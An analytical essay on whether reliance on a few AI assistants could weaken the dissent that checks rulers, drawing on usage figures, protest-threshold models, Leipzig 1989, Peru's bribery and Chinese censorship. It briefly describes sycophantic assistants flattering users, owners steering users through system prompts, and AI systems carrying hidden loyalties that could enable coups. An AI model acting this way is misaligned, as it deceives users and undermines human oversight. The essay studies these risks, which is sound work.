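# Whether reliance on a few AI assistants weakens the dissent that checks concentrated power

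## The argument and its five steps

AI assistants are chatbots and writing tools that answer questions, give advice, and draft or edit text. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that learns to produce text by training on large amounts of it, and many products can use the same model. The best-known assistant is ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI. More than a billion people now use AI assistants, most of which come from a few companies.

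One worry about so many people taking advice and wording from so few AI assistants is that it could weaken the disagreement that limits political power. Rulers and very rich owners face limits partly because citizens, officials, journalists and soldiers can openly disagree with them or refuse to cooperate. Both count here as dissent. Power is concentrated when so few people control political or economic decisions that others can no longer readily remove or restrain them. If relying on a few assistants leaves people with less to say against such a group, or less willing to say it, dissent becomes a weaker check on the group and pluralism weakens too. Pluralism means that people hold and voice many independent views, and that those views can compete.

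The argument breaks into five claims:

1. Many people rely on few assistants.
2. An assistant changes what its user thinks or writes.
3. The changes run the same way across users.
4. The changes reduce dissent aimed at people in power.
5. That dissent is what restrains people in power.

Usage data can show whether many people rely on few assistants. Researchers can test whether an assistant changes its users by giving it to a random half of a group, then comparing the two halves' opinions or texts. They need a separate measurement to learn whether the changes run in the same direction, because each user might move in a different one. The claim about dissent is narrower still, since ten thousand essays on remote work could come out nearly identical without any effect on who criticizes a president. Whether dissent restrains rulers is a question for political history. That claim would fail if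 rulers turned out to hold back mainly for other reasons, such as rival armies or a shortage of money.

The argument works only if all five steps hold. If step 1 is certain and each later step has an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 41%.

### Who makes the argument

The case for steps 2 and 3 comes largely from psychology and computer science. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that LLMs narrow variation in language, perspective and reasoning. One example of variation in reasoning is that Menominee children, who are Native American, often grouped animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat, while European-American children tended to group them by taxonomic category.

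The mechanism Sourati and colleagues describe starts with training. An LLM learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text before it. That favors likely continuations, so rare phrasings and unusual lines of thought appear less often than they do among people. Companies then tune the model toward answers that human raters prefer, which tends to reduce stylistic variety further. Millions of users receive similar suggestions and absorb some of them. Developers also train later models partly on text that earlier models produced, which reinforces the narrowing. Sourati and colleagues add that the narrowing leads toward the norms of English-speaking, wealthy populations, who are overrepresented in the training text, rather than toward a neutral middle.

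It is less clear how much of this affects people's opinions. Much of the evidence on perspective concerns what models write when researchers question them, rather than what users believe afterward. The review lists the lack of long-term studies of users among its open questions. Its subject is creativity and collective problem-solving. It mentions public discourse but doesn't explain how a ruler would benefit, so steps 4 and 5 need other sources.

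In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described three developments that could leave a small elite in control of the world's main political and economic decisions: deliberate power grabs, economic changes that take away most people's bargaining power, and damage to "epistemics", meaning people's ability to make sense of events and respond to them. Epistemics matters because a would-be autocrat who needs votes has to win over a majority, or at least a legislature. People who judge their own interests correctly will refuse an arrangement that doesn't serve them, but they may agree to it if they misjudge those interests.

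Hadshar gives the example of a United States that still holds elections and has not repealed the right to vote. Small groups inside the parties pick the candidates, with more and more automated help from biased AI systems that technology companies run. The candidates compete over state handouts, and voters go along because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes.

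She also told Qureshi that narrower groups are probably more important checks than the general public, and asked how journalists and the Supreme Court will get and analyze information in ten or twenty years. If she is right, the habits of a few thousand reporters and judges could matter more than those of a hundred million ordinary users, and a national survey would barely detect them.

Two features of her view limit how far it supports the five steps. She expects AI to eventually do most or all human work, and she said that if AI had stopped improving at the end of 2025, she would worry about moderate rather than extreme concentration of power. Automation would also directly undercut step 5. Strikes and refusals restrain rulers because rulers need people's labor. If machines supply that labor, even loud, unanimous dissent could fail to restrain them. This worry is serious, but it doesn't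 depend on assistants making people think alike.

Jackson and Woolley (2025) similarly predict in *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* that AI may concentrate wealth and power while leaving the appearance of democracy intact, and that economic trends may further weaken trustworthy sources of information.

The opposing view is that assistants inform citizens and make opposition easier. Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026) reports that Lakshmi Iyer, an author in Pennsylvania, used the assistant Claude to build a volunteer, nonpartisan website that helps voters find out who is on their ballot. Hadshar grants that if AI tools make it easy for many people to coordinate, the majority could become much more powerful than it has ever been.

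### Many users, few assistants

*ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*, from The News in Data, reports that OpenAI was citing 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT by late September 2026. On December 3, a Chinese news item relaying a Bloomberg report, DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, put the total above 1.2 billion, with more than 100 million paying. *Gemini app gained 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini app has passed a billion monthly users, after gaining 350 million in a year. Meta announced a billion monthly users for Meta AI in May 2025 and has given no total since.

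These figures shouldn't be added together, because many people use more than one assistant and each company counts users in its own way. Gemini and Meta AI are also built into products that people already had, such as Android phones and WhatsApp. The analytics firm Sensor Tower applies one method to every app. Its estimates for May 2026, given in The News in Data, are about 1.1 billion monthly users for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini (Google announced 900 million that month) and 245 million for Anthropic's Claude.

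The market's measured concentration depends on whether one counts users or time spent. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports Sensor Tower's estimates for the end of May, which give ChatGPT 46.4% of users, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, for a total of 84.4%. These seem to be shares of the assistants' summed audiences, which count a person who uses two assistants twice, because dividing each assistant's users by its share gives about 2.4 billion every time. Sensor Tower (2026) found that ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese assistant DeepSeek accounted for nearly 90% of the time spent in assistant apps in the first quarter of the year.

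Use looks more concentrated when measured by sessions than by users. The firm Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, and that no rival reached 10%, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). The six did not include Meta AI. Sessions are probably the better measure for this argument, because an assistant can only influence someone who is using it, and a user total counts a person who opens Gemini once a month the same as one who consults ChatGPT all day.

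Measured by users, however, the market is becoming less concentrated. Fortune (2026), citing the data provider Apptopia, reports that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% about a year later. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a market that is both growing and fragmenting. These figures clearly support the claim that people rely on a few assistants, but the claim that they rely on one holds only when usage is measured by sessions.

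Counting brand names may also overstate how many independent sources there are, because companies sell access to their models through an API, which lets other firms' software send text to a model and get text back. A count of the products that share each model would be the right measure, but the available evidence is indirect. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, reports that traffic through Google's API rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute, and that the API business brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue. A lot of other companies' software therefore runs on these models, but the totals don't show how much of that traffic is political or personal advice rather than programming and routine paperwork.

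Politics is a small part of what people ask chatbots about, at least in the United States. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey which found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and that 42% of those users search for information with them. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports on a later Pew survey of 5,273 adults, conducted from October 12 to 18, in which 8% used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. That share equals roughly 20 million people. In September, the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation found a much higher rate, about one voter in five, with similar rates among Democrats and Republicans. Because that survey covered only voters and asked about election news and voting in general, Pew's 8% is the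 safer estimate for the general public.

Some of these people want advice as well as facts. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes voters who use AI to research their ballots and even to choose a candidate, and McQue reports that chatbots have recommended candidates and got voting facts wrong. So step 1 holds for assistants in general, but for political advice it holds for a minority, which is large enough to swing a close election if its members all shifted their votes the same way.

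### Two routes to harm

The narrowing that Sourati and colleagues describe is unplanned convergence. It follows from how companies train models and from many people using the same ones, and nobody has to intend it. Steering is a deliberate change to an assistant, by its owner or a government, that pushes users toward a chosen view. An owner can steer by retraining the model or, more cheaply, by editing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives an assistant before the user's first message.

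Unplanned convergence and deliberate steering need separate evidence. If people who write essays with an assistant produce essays that resemble each other, that supports unplanned convergence, but it doesn't show whether the company could move those writers to a side of its choosing, or would ever try. If researchers instruct an assistant to argue for one side and its users drift that way, then steering can work on those users, at least for a while. That result doesn't show whether an assistant nobody tampered with makes people's writing or views more alike.

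The routes also depend on different steps. Under steering, step 3 follows almost automatically, because the same instruction reaches every user and pushes in the same direction. It is more doubtful that someone who controls a popular assistant wants to use it this way and can get away with it. Unplanned convergence doesn't require anyone to intend it, but the sameness has to arise by itself and also happen to favor people in power.

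Competition also helps unevenly. A user who notices that one assistant has become a mouthpiece can switch to another, but switching does little against convergence if rival companies train similar models on similar text.

Hadshar told Qureshi that she finds deliberate action by powerful people more worrying than structural drift, and that she thinks it is more likely. She also expects people to abandon assistants that become grossly unreliable, but she worries about bias mild enough that they keep using the assistant.

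### Average shift and convergence

An average shift and convergence can each happen without the other. An average shift is a change in a population's mean opinion, while convergence is a reduction in the differences between users in their texts, opinions or decisions.

Suppose five citizens rate a proposal to let the president postpone an election, using a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 10 (strongly in favor). Assume that anyone who rates it 3 or below will oppose it in public.

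| Case | Scores | Mean | Average distance from the mean | Public opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before using an assistant | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| Average shift alone | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Convergence alone | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Both | 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Users move further toward their own side | 0, 2, 5, 8, 10 | 5 | 3.2 | 2 |
| Convergence on opposition | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3 | 2 | 0.4 | 5 |

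An experimenter would need to report both the mean and the spread of the scores to detect both a shift in the average and convergence. In the case where the scores converge around 5, the mean alone would not show the convergence, although half of the public opposition has gone.

Users may move further toward their own side, because assistants tend to be sycophantic, meaning that they agree with users, flatter them, or supply arguments for what they already think. Tech Times UK reports that Adam Johnson, a West Virginia voter who spent hours discussing his ballot with ChatGPT, called it "a people pleaser". If users commonly shift this way, assistants do change them, as step 2 requires, but step 3 fails for political opinions and the population ends up further apart than it began.

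Whether convergence weakens or strengthens dissent depends on which opinion people converge on. When the five citizens converge on opposition, they think nearly alike, and all five will oppose the postponement. People who resist a ruler need to agree at least on their opposition, and they usually need to know that they agree, as the East German crowds of 1989 did.

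## How dissent restrains a ruler: East Germany in 1989

In June 1953, 500,000 people in the German Democratic Republic (GDR), the communist state in eastern Germany, joined a revolt against their government. The authorities crushed it and announced 25 deaths. Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, cites archive material suggesting that hundreds may have died. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of until 1989, as Lohmann (1997) notes in a later essay, *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?*

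The protests that brought down the GDR grew out of a church in Leipzig, a city of about half a million people, where a small congregation had met on Mondays since the early 1980s to pray for peace. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* (the SED was the ruling party) puts the crowd there on September 4, 1989 at around 1,200. The Local reports that the authorities allowed this first protest because Western journalists were watching, but arrested activists and tried to break up the crowds by force in later weeks. About 8,000 people still came on September 25. On October 2, up to 20,000 marched around the city's ring road while security forces tried to block them, according to *October 2, 1989*, from the Leipzig museum Runde Ecke.

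A week later the crowd reached about 70,000. The leadership had threatened to use the army (Chronik der Wende, *Monday demonstrations*) but held back. *A milestone for freedom* (Kudascheff, 2014) calls that evening the turning point. *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989* (European History Online) puts the crowd at 120,000 on October 16. *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)* (German History in Documents and Images) gives an estimate of 250,000 for October 23, five days after Egon Krenz replaced Erich Honecker as party leader. Attendance peaked on November 6 at more than 300,000, by Lohmann's count. The Berlin Wall fell three days later, and within a year the GDR had ceased to exist.

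The crowd had grown about 250-fold in nine weeks. The number of people who disliked the government can't have grown nearly as fast, so something else must have changed. Lohmann points to research showing that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms had made protest in the GDR seem less dangerous, which is part of the explanation. But Gorbachev had been in power since 1985, and his reforms don't explain why the crowd more than doubled from one Monday to the next.

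### What the crowds revealed

Someone who dislikes the government but expects punishment for opposing it will usually pretend to support it, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. East Germans could observe only each other's public behavior, so a discontented citizen had good reason to think that most others were loyal. In *Now out of Never*, Kuran (1991) argues that East Europeans misled themselves as well as everyone else, and so gave governments they privately despised an "aura of invincibility".

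This is why private discontent does not restrain a ruler. A government can ignore a million unhappy people if each of them expects to protest alone, but they become dangerous once they learn that others are unhappy too. This is one reason rulers work hard to control broadcasters and censor posts.

In Lohmann's slightly different account, East Germans know that the government has treated them badly, but not whether it treats most people that way. Each Monday's turnout gave them evidence. She calls the process an informational cascade, in which each person acts partly on what earlier people's actions reveal. How much opposition a protest reveals depends on how its turnout compares with what people expected. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of this research, describes her result that even a small protest can reveal very strong opposition, and then grow explosively,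 if it is larger than expected. A crowd of 8,000 was startling a week after violent arrests, but in late October it would have looked like a sign that the movement was collapsing.

Who marches also matters. Onlookers learn a good deal more from a march that includes their own coworkers than from one made up of known activists, who would have marched anyway.

Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, objects that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until after an uprising. Beforehand, a nation hiding its discontent behaves just like a contented one, so the theory risks explaining every revolution in hindsight and predicting none. Kuran accepts part of this, since his theory implies that revolutions will keep surprising people. The notes to both historical studies also contain a partial reply. A youth research institute in Leipzig ran anonymous written polls under communism,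 usually with more than 1,000 respondents, and such polls can in principle distinguish hidden discontent from contentment in advance. Lohmann judges that the public was largely unaware of the results. In Czechoslovakia, Kuran records, the official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers not to show it even to friends. Both governments evidently thought it dangerous to make the figures public.

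### Ten people and their thresholds

Kuran explains the sudden growth with an example of ten people. Each has a threshold, the share of others who must already be protesting before that person joins. For simplicity, each protester counts as ten percentage points. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 percent.

The person with a threshold of 0 protests regardless, which brings the protest to 10%. Everyone else needs at least 20%, so it stops there. If the second person's threshold drops from 20 to 10, that person joins too, which makes 20%. The person at 20 then joins, which makes 30%, and the protest keeps growing by one person at a time until nine are protesting and only the person at 100 stays home.

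The other nine people are unchanged, and the average threshold has fallen by one point. Kuran (1989) concludes in *Sparks and prairie fires* that a government can look unshakeable and still lose its support after a slight rise in the opposition's apparent size.

If the person with a threshold of 0 emigrates, goes to prison or decides to wait for someone else to start, nobody protests.

| Group | Thresholds (%) | Average | Protesters |
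|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47 | 1 |
| Second person moves to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46 | 9 |
| Then the person at 0 leaves | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 51 | 0 |
| Everyone is eager, but nobody will start | 10 for all ten | 10 | 0 |

The last group is by far the most willing to protest, but it does nothing. Macy and Evtushenko make the same comparison with larger numbers. An eager group in which nobody has a threshold of zero never acts, while in a less eager group with thresholds from 0 to 99, everyone ends up protesting. The few earliest dissenters can therefore matter more than average opinion.

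Chance plays a large part too. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (2026) uses sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 model to analyze groups with a single instigator, whose threshold is 0. In a group of ten, if the other nine thresholds fall at random between 0 and 100, the instigator stays alone when all nine are above 10, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39%. The chance that all ten end up protesting is 10%. Two countries with equally unhappy citizens could easily have different histories, so Leipzig alone supports only limited conclusions.

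In an invented example, the person at 0 asks an AI assistant for help with a leaflet, and its cautious advice persuades her to wait until somebody else has gone first. Her threshold rises to 10, and nobody protests in the group where nine people would have. A survey would find nine people with unchanged views and one who had become slightly more careful. The example is not evidence that assistants have any such effect. People willing to protest alone are also probably the hardest to talk out of it. The second person, whose move from 20 to 10 let the protest spread, seems easier to influence, and an assistant could just as well make that person bolder.

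The arithmetic leaves out how people find each other. *Modeling revolutions in networked societies* (2025) models the Tunisian uprising and lets people form new ties as they become active. One person's revolt can then tip a whole society into revolt without prior coordination. If the network stays fixed, or new ties don't last, the number of rebels rises gradually instead.

In the GDR, the churches supplied many of these ties. Berliner Zeitung's *Peaceful Revolution* (2025) reports research that traced a network of personal contacts among pastors across the whole country. No group organized the October 9 gathering, according to the publisher of *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995). Both can be true, because for years pastors had kept open a place and a weekly hour at which 70,000 people could turn up without being summoned. An account based only on thresholds misses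 the pastors' work, and Slee also criticizes cascade theories for treating such organizations and institutions as marginal.

### When the ruler harms only one group

Leipzig's marchers had a common grievance. Rulers often avoid creating one by harming some citizens and leaving the rest alone. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) models this as a game between a ruler and two groups of citizens, in which resistance works only if both groups resist.

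In a made-up example of the problem, groups A and B each start with 8 units, and the ruler takes 3 from B. A group that resists loses 1 unit whether or not the ruler falls. If both resist, the ruler falls and B gets its 3 units back.

| | B gives in | B resists |
|---|---|---|
| A stays out | A has 8, B has 5 | A has 8, B has 4 |
| A resists | A has 7, B has 5 | A has 7, B has 7 |

In a single round, A does better by staying out, whatever B does, because it keeps 8 units instead of 7. B can predict this, and resisting alone would leave it with 4 units instead of 5, so it gives in and the ruler keeps the 3 units. The two groups end up with a total of 13 units, instead of the 14 they would have had if both had resisted. A does better by staying out even if it disapproves of the ruler and knows as much as B about what has happened.

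Repeated rounds change A's calculation, because A may be the next target. Suppose B will help A later only if A helps B now. By staying out, A saves 1 unit today, but the ruler can then take 3 from A in a later round with no one to stop it. Preventing even one such loss justifies helping, as long as A values a unit then at more than a third of a unit now. The rounds must have no known end, because A would stay out of any round that both groups knew to be the last. If the ruler expects both groups to resist, it takes nothing, so neither group loses anything by resisting and both keep 8. Weingast calls such an arrangement self-enforcing because officials respect the limits out of self-interest.

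Repetition makes this outcome possible but does not guarantee it. The ruler can give A a share of what it takes from B. The groups may also disagree about what counts as a violation. Suppose the ruler postpones an election during a flood. B considers this an attack on democracy, but A considers it a sensible delay and does not protest. B concludes that A has broken the bargain, and does not protest when the ruler later targets A. The ruler has then acted against both groups without facing their combined opposition, even though neither has become more obedient.

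To act together, both groups need to recognize the same line, and each needs to know that the other does too. Law can supply that line. Dragu and Polborn (2021) argue that human rights laws can coordinate people's expectations when those laws are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on.

Some kinds of agreement help dissent, as with the five citizens who converged on opposition, and this complicates the worry about assistants. *Oppose Autocracy without Support for Democracy*, a study of China, examines people who are dissatisfied with the autocracy but don't want a democracy. Such people may have little interest in joining a movement for democracy, and if they do form a coalition with democrats, it can break up over what should come next. A population with more varied political aims could therefore be easier to rule. If assistants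 gave A and B the same accurate account of when a president may postpone an election, joint resistance might become more likely even though the two groups' views had converged.

Resistance requires agreement about the limits on power, and people can agree on those limits while disagreeing about taxes, religion and whom to vote for. But if their common account comes from one assistant, the assistant's owner could steer that account by having it describe the postponement to both groups as routine.

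### Do people join because others do?

An experiment in Hong Kong found that people were less willing to join a protest when they expected a larger crowd, the reverse of what the threshold model assumes. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, asked people whether they planned to attend an upcoming protest against the authorities and how many others they expected to go, and rewarded accurate answers. One day before the protest, the researchers gave a random subset truthful information about other participants' plans. They then asked again about expected turnout and tracked who went.

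People became less likely to protest when they learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought, and more likely when they learned it would be lower. Economists would call these protesters strategic substitutes. The working-paper version, *Are Protests Games of Strategic Complements or Substitutes?* (2017), reports that the finding was consistent across the experiment and that survey evidence supported it. Because people were randomly chosen to receive the information, the experiment is better evidence about individual motives than the pattern of Leipzig's crowds.

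*Strategic Interdependence in Political Movements and Countermovements* reports an experiment that shifted activists' beliefs about turnout before two right-wing rallies in Germany. The same pattern also appeared among the right-wing activists, although the experiment measured their intentions rather than attendance.

A small model in Lohmann's 1997 essay shows how the findings from Leipzig and Hong Kong could both be right. Ten people decide whether to join a revolt that succeeds if at least three take part. Everyone benefits from success, including those who stay home, so a purely self-interested person has a reason to go only if exactly two of the other nine go. If each of the others has a 5% chance of going, the probability that exactly two go is about 6%. That probability rises to about 31% if each has a 22% chance of going, and falls back to 7% if each has a 50% chance. News of higher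 turnout therefore encourages people while the revolt looks too small to succeed and discourages them once it looks likely to succeed without them. Leipzig in September 1989 was plausibly in the first situation. Hong Kong had seen large marches for years and was plausibly nearer the second, though this is a guess about two very different places.

The model explains only part of what happened, and Lohmann acknowledges that crowds of tens or hundreds of thousands are a challenge for theories of this kind. Hardly anyone in a crowd of 70,000 can expect to change the outcome. In *Who were 'the people'?*, Dale quotes a Leipzig protester whose best moment was walking into the crowd alone and shouting. The protester recalled, "I saw police but felt no fear." That person's motives seem to have had little to do with the chance of changing the outcome.

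Large crowds aren't always safe, either. Slee points out that both Kuran and Lohmann assume safety in numbers, and that Tiananmen Square didn't become safer as more people gathered there. The GDR's 1953 revolt supports this objection, since the authorities crushed it even though it was larger than any Leipzig demonstration.

A later experiment in Hong Kong suggests that protest can spread without anyone changing their mind. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2019) used indirect incentives to bring randomly chosen university students to one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, but their political beliefs and preferences hadn't changed. Studies of AI assistants that measure only opinions could therefore miss an effect on dissent.

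In a democracy, citizens can restrain a leader by voting for someone else, which is much easier than marching. *Democracy in America?* (Graham and Svolik, 2020) tested how many Americans would do so by asking them to choose between hypothetical candidates with different parties and policies. Some candidates also held undemocratic positions, such as ignoring court rulings or closing polling stations in areas that favored the other party. Only about 3.5% of voters would abandon their preferred candidate over such a position. Voters say they value democracy when asked directly, but most value their party or their policies more.

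The few voters who switch away from an undemocratic candidate can still decide a close election. But their small number suggests that ordinary voters were already a weak check on such candidates before many of them had used an AI assistant. If assistants made voters a little more alike, that check might not weaken much further. The effect on the few who switch would matter more, as would the effect on people whose jobs let them obstruct a leader directly.

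### Officials and soldiers

On October 9 the marchers' safety depended on whether leaders would order an attack and whether others would carry it out. Gene Sharp, who studied nonviolent resistance, made the best-known statement of the general point, which Posner quotes in *Introduction to Activism*. Sharp held that rulers have no power of their own and depend on the cooperation of the population and of the institutions they govern. A president can't personally arrest a thousand people. Police must make the arrests, clerks must process them, and judges must let them stand.

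Refusing is risky for each of these people, and the risk depends on what the others do. An officer who refuses alone to fire may face a court-martial, but if a whole regiment refuses, the government probably can no longer punish it. Thresholds therefore apply to officials too, though the group may number a few dozen and its members often know each other. Dragu and Polborn apply their argument about law to this case: if administrators all know which orders are illegitimate, and know that their colleagues know it, each can expect more of the others to refuse.

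Mass protest can make officials more likely to refuse orders. Armitage explains in *How Popular Movements Achieve Regime Change*, a newsletter summarizing work by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, that security forces come from the society they police and are less willing to attack a movement that resembles their own communities. Varied participation therefore matters as well as size, because a march that includes the officers' relatives and neighbors is harder to break up than an equally large march of students. Chenoweth attributes part of the decline in movements' success since 2010 to governments that have learned from this. They now train and screen their forces to prevent defection, and some send in units with no local ties to the protesters.

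AI could take that adaptation much further. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group seizing power has always needed many other people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove that need. A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that a government later adopts, and the loyalty might go unnoticed until someone used it. A few people with exclusive access to the most capable systems could also gain an overwhelming advantage in planning, persuasion or cyberattack.

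These routes to power don't depend on what officials and soldiers think, so the paper's remedies concern the AI systems themselves. The paper recommends that developers train AI to refuse to help with coups and let outsiders test it for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that several parties share access to the strongest capabilities. A government that buys AI from several providers would have some protection of the same kind. Where officials and soldiers are still human, a ruler has to worry about what they believe and whether they expect their colleagues to obey.

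## What rulers silence: Peru's broadcasters and China's internet

Rulers can't silence everyone, so where they spend money and effort is evidence of which dissent they think is dangerous. Peru and China have left unusually good evidence of this kind. In the 1990s, the head of Peru's intelligence service kept receipts for his bribes. China's censors delete many posts after they have appeared online, so researchers can compare what disappears with what stays.

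### What a television channel cost

Alberto Fujimori became president of Peru in 1990. He closed Congress two years later, then brought back elections and won them in 1995 and 2000, though many people considered the second vote rigged. His intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept him in power by bribing judges, legislators and media owners. Montesinos made many of them sign receipts or contracts, and he filmed the payments so that he could threaten anyone who later turned on him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, tapes and later testimony to list the prices he paid in bribes from 1998 to 2000.

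| Who took the money | Usual monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total | How many Montesinos needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess | Three of five on the Supreme Court |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 | Ten more votes in a Congress of 120 |
| Owners of the three biggest private channels | About $500,000 to $1.5 million | Over $3 million for all television | Every widely watched channel |

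The owners of Channel 2 let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired, in exchange for $500,000 a month. They also agreed to broadcast nothing about candidates for president or Congress without his written approval. He told associates that he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. One tabloid charged $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short article.

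The owners were richer than judges or legislators, so a few thousand dollars a month would hardly have tempted them. This is the simplest explanation for the difference in price, but the channels were also deep in debt, and McMillan and Zoido think two other reasons mattered more.

One reason is that television owners had more bargaining power than legislators. Fujimori's party held 51 seats in 2000, so Montesinos needed ten of the 69 opposition members for a majority, and if one asked for too much he could go to another. He bribed twelve to change parties and five to stay in theirs as informers. He could not replace a television owner in this way. Suppose, with invented figures, that silence on all five private channels is worth $5 million a month to a ruler, and silence on only four is worth nothing because the fifth will broadcast the scandal. Once he has bought four, the last owner can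 ask for nearly the whole $5 million. Every owner can reason this way, so together they should get a large share of what the scheme is worth.

The other reason is that television helps citizens resist together. In Weingast's game, people resist a ruler only if they expect others to resist too. Viewers of a broadcast learn what the government has done, and they also know that everyone else has heard about it. Judges and legislators depend on that publicity, because a ruling against the government has little force if the public never learns of it. McMillan and Zoido therefore argue that controlling the courts was worth nothing to Montesinos unless he also controlled television, which was worth something on its own.

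### How far prices measure a check

The argument from prices relies on revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they value. Montesinos paid more than $3 million a month for television, so he must have thought it was worth at least that much. The low price of judges is less reliable evidence that they were a weak check, since it was low partly because so many were for sale. A single judge with the final say over elections could have charged far more.

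The list also leaves out anyone Montesinos controlled without cash. He decided military promotions, and by 2000 his appointees held all 17 top posts. Thirteen of them were his former classmates from the military academy. Ranking institutions' importance by cash bribes would put the army last, which can't be right for a government that had closed Congress by force.

Threats affected the prices too. Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down $19 million for a government veto over his news programs. In 1997, after the channel had reported on torture inside the intelligence service and on Montesinos's income, the government revoked his citizenship. Only citizens could own a channel, and a compliant judge gave Ivcher's to the minority shareholders. These moves also hurt the government, leading to demonstrations in Lima and a condemnation from the US House of Representatives.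 The other owners could see that refusing was dangerous, but also that Montesinos would rather pay them than take away another channel.

Finally, prices record what Montesinos believed, and he was wrong about at least one channel.

### The channel outside the scheme

Channel N was a cable channel with tens of thousands of subscribers in a country of 28 million. Montesinos never bribed it. Its owner was *El Comercio*, a profitable old newspaper that may have been impossible to buy. Montesinos was contemptuous of the paper's print run of 80,000 and said he worried instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

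On September 14, 2000, opposition politicians showed the press a tape that Montesinos's bookkeeper had taken from his office. It showed Montesinos paying a congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play it down, but Channel N showed the tape over and over, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who didn't subscribe. The other channels then broadcast it too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it that silence no longer helped. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax.

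This is good evidence that one small independent source can undo control of all the large ones, but not that exposure is usually enough. Peru's economy had been growing slowly for three years, and the election had already brought people into the streets. Newspapers had made similar accusations before, and Montesinos could deny those, but now anyone could watch him count out the money. McMillan and Zoido compare Ukraine, where an opposition politician released secret recordings that same year of President Leonid Kuchma ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands of people demonstrated, but Kuchma stayed in office.

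### What China's censors delete

Chinese censors mostly read posts by hand and usually take up to a day to remove one, so a fast enough program can copy a post first and check later whether it is still there. King, Pan and Roberts did this on 1,382 websites during the first half of 2011 for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). They collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a video game, and analyzed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors removed about 13% of posts overall.

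The researchers then identified 87 sudden surges in posting and the event behind each. When the event was a protest, or something else likely to bring people together outside the government's control, the share of posts removed was on average 27 percentage points higher than for posts on the same topic at other times. During surges about government policy or other news, the share was slightly lower than usual.

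Whether a post criticized the government made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. For three events linked to collective action, including protests in Inner Mongolia, they removed about 80% of both supportive and critical posts. For three policy subjects, including the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both. They deleted a post that condemned a bomber in Fuzhou and praised the government's housing policy, but left up one that accused the Communist Party of breaking a 60-year-old promise of democracy. They also deleted a false rumor that iodine in salt protects against radiation, which had nothing to do with politics but had sent crowds to the shops. The exceptions were pornography and criticism of the censors, which they removed all the time.

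Censors removed posts about protests, even disapproving ones, as well as calls to protest. This makes sense if people have thresholds for joining in, since readers learn from any report of a protest that others are already willing to act.

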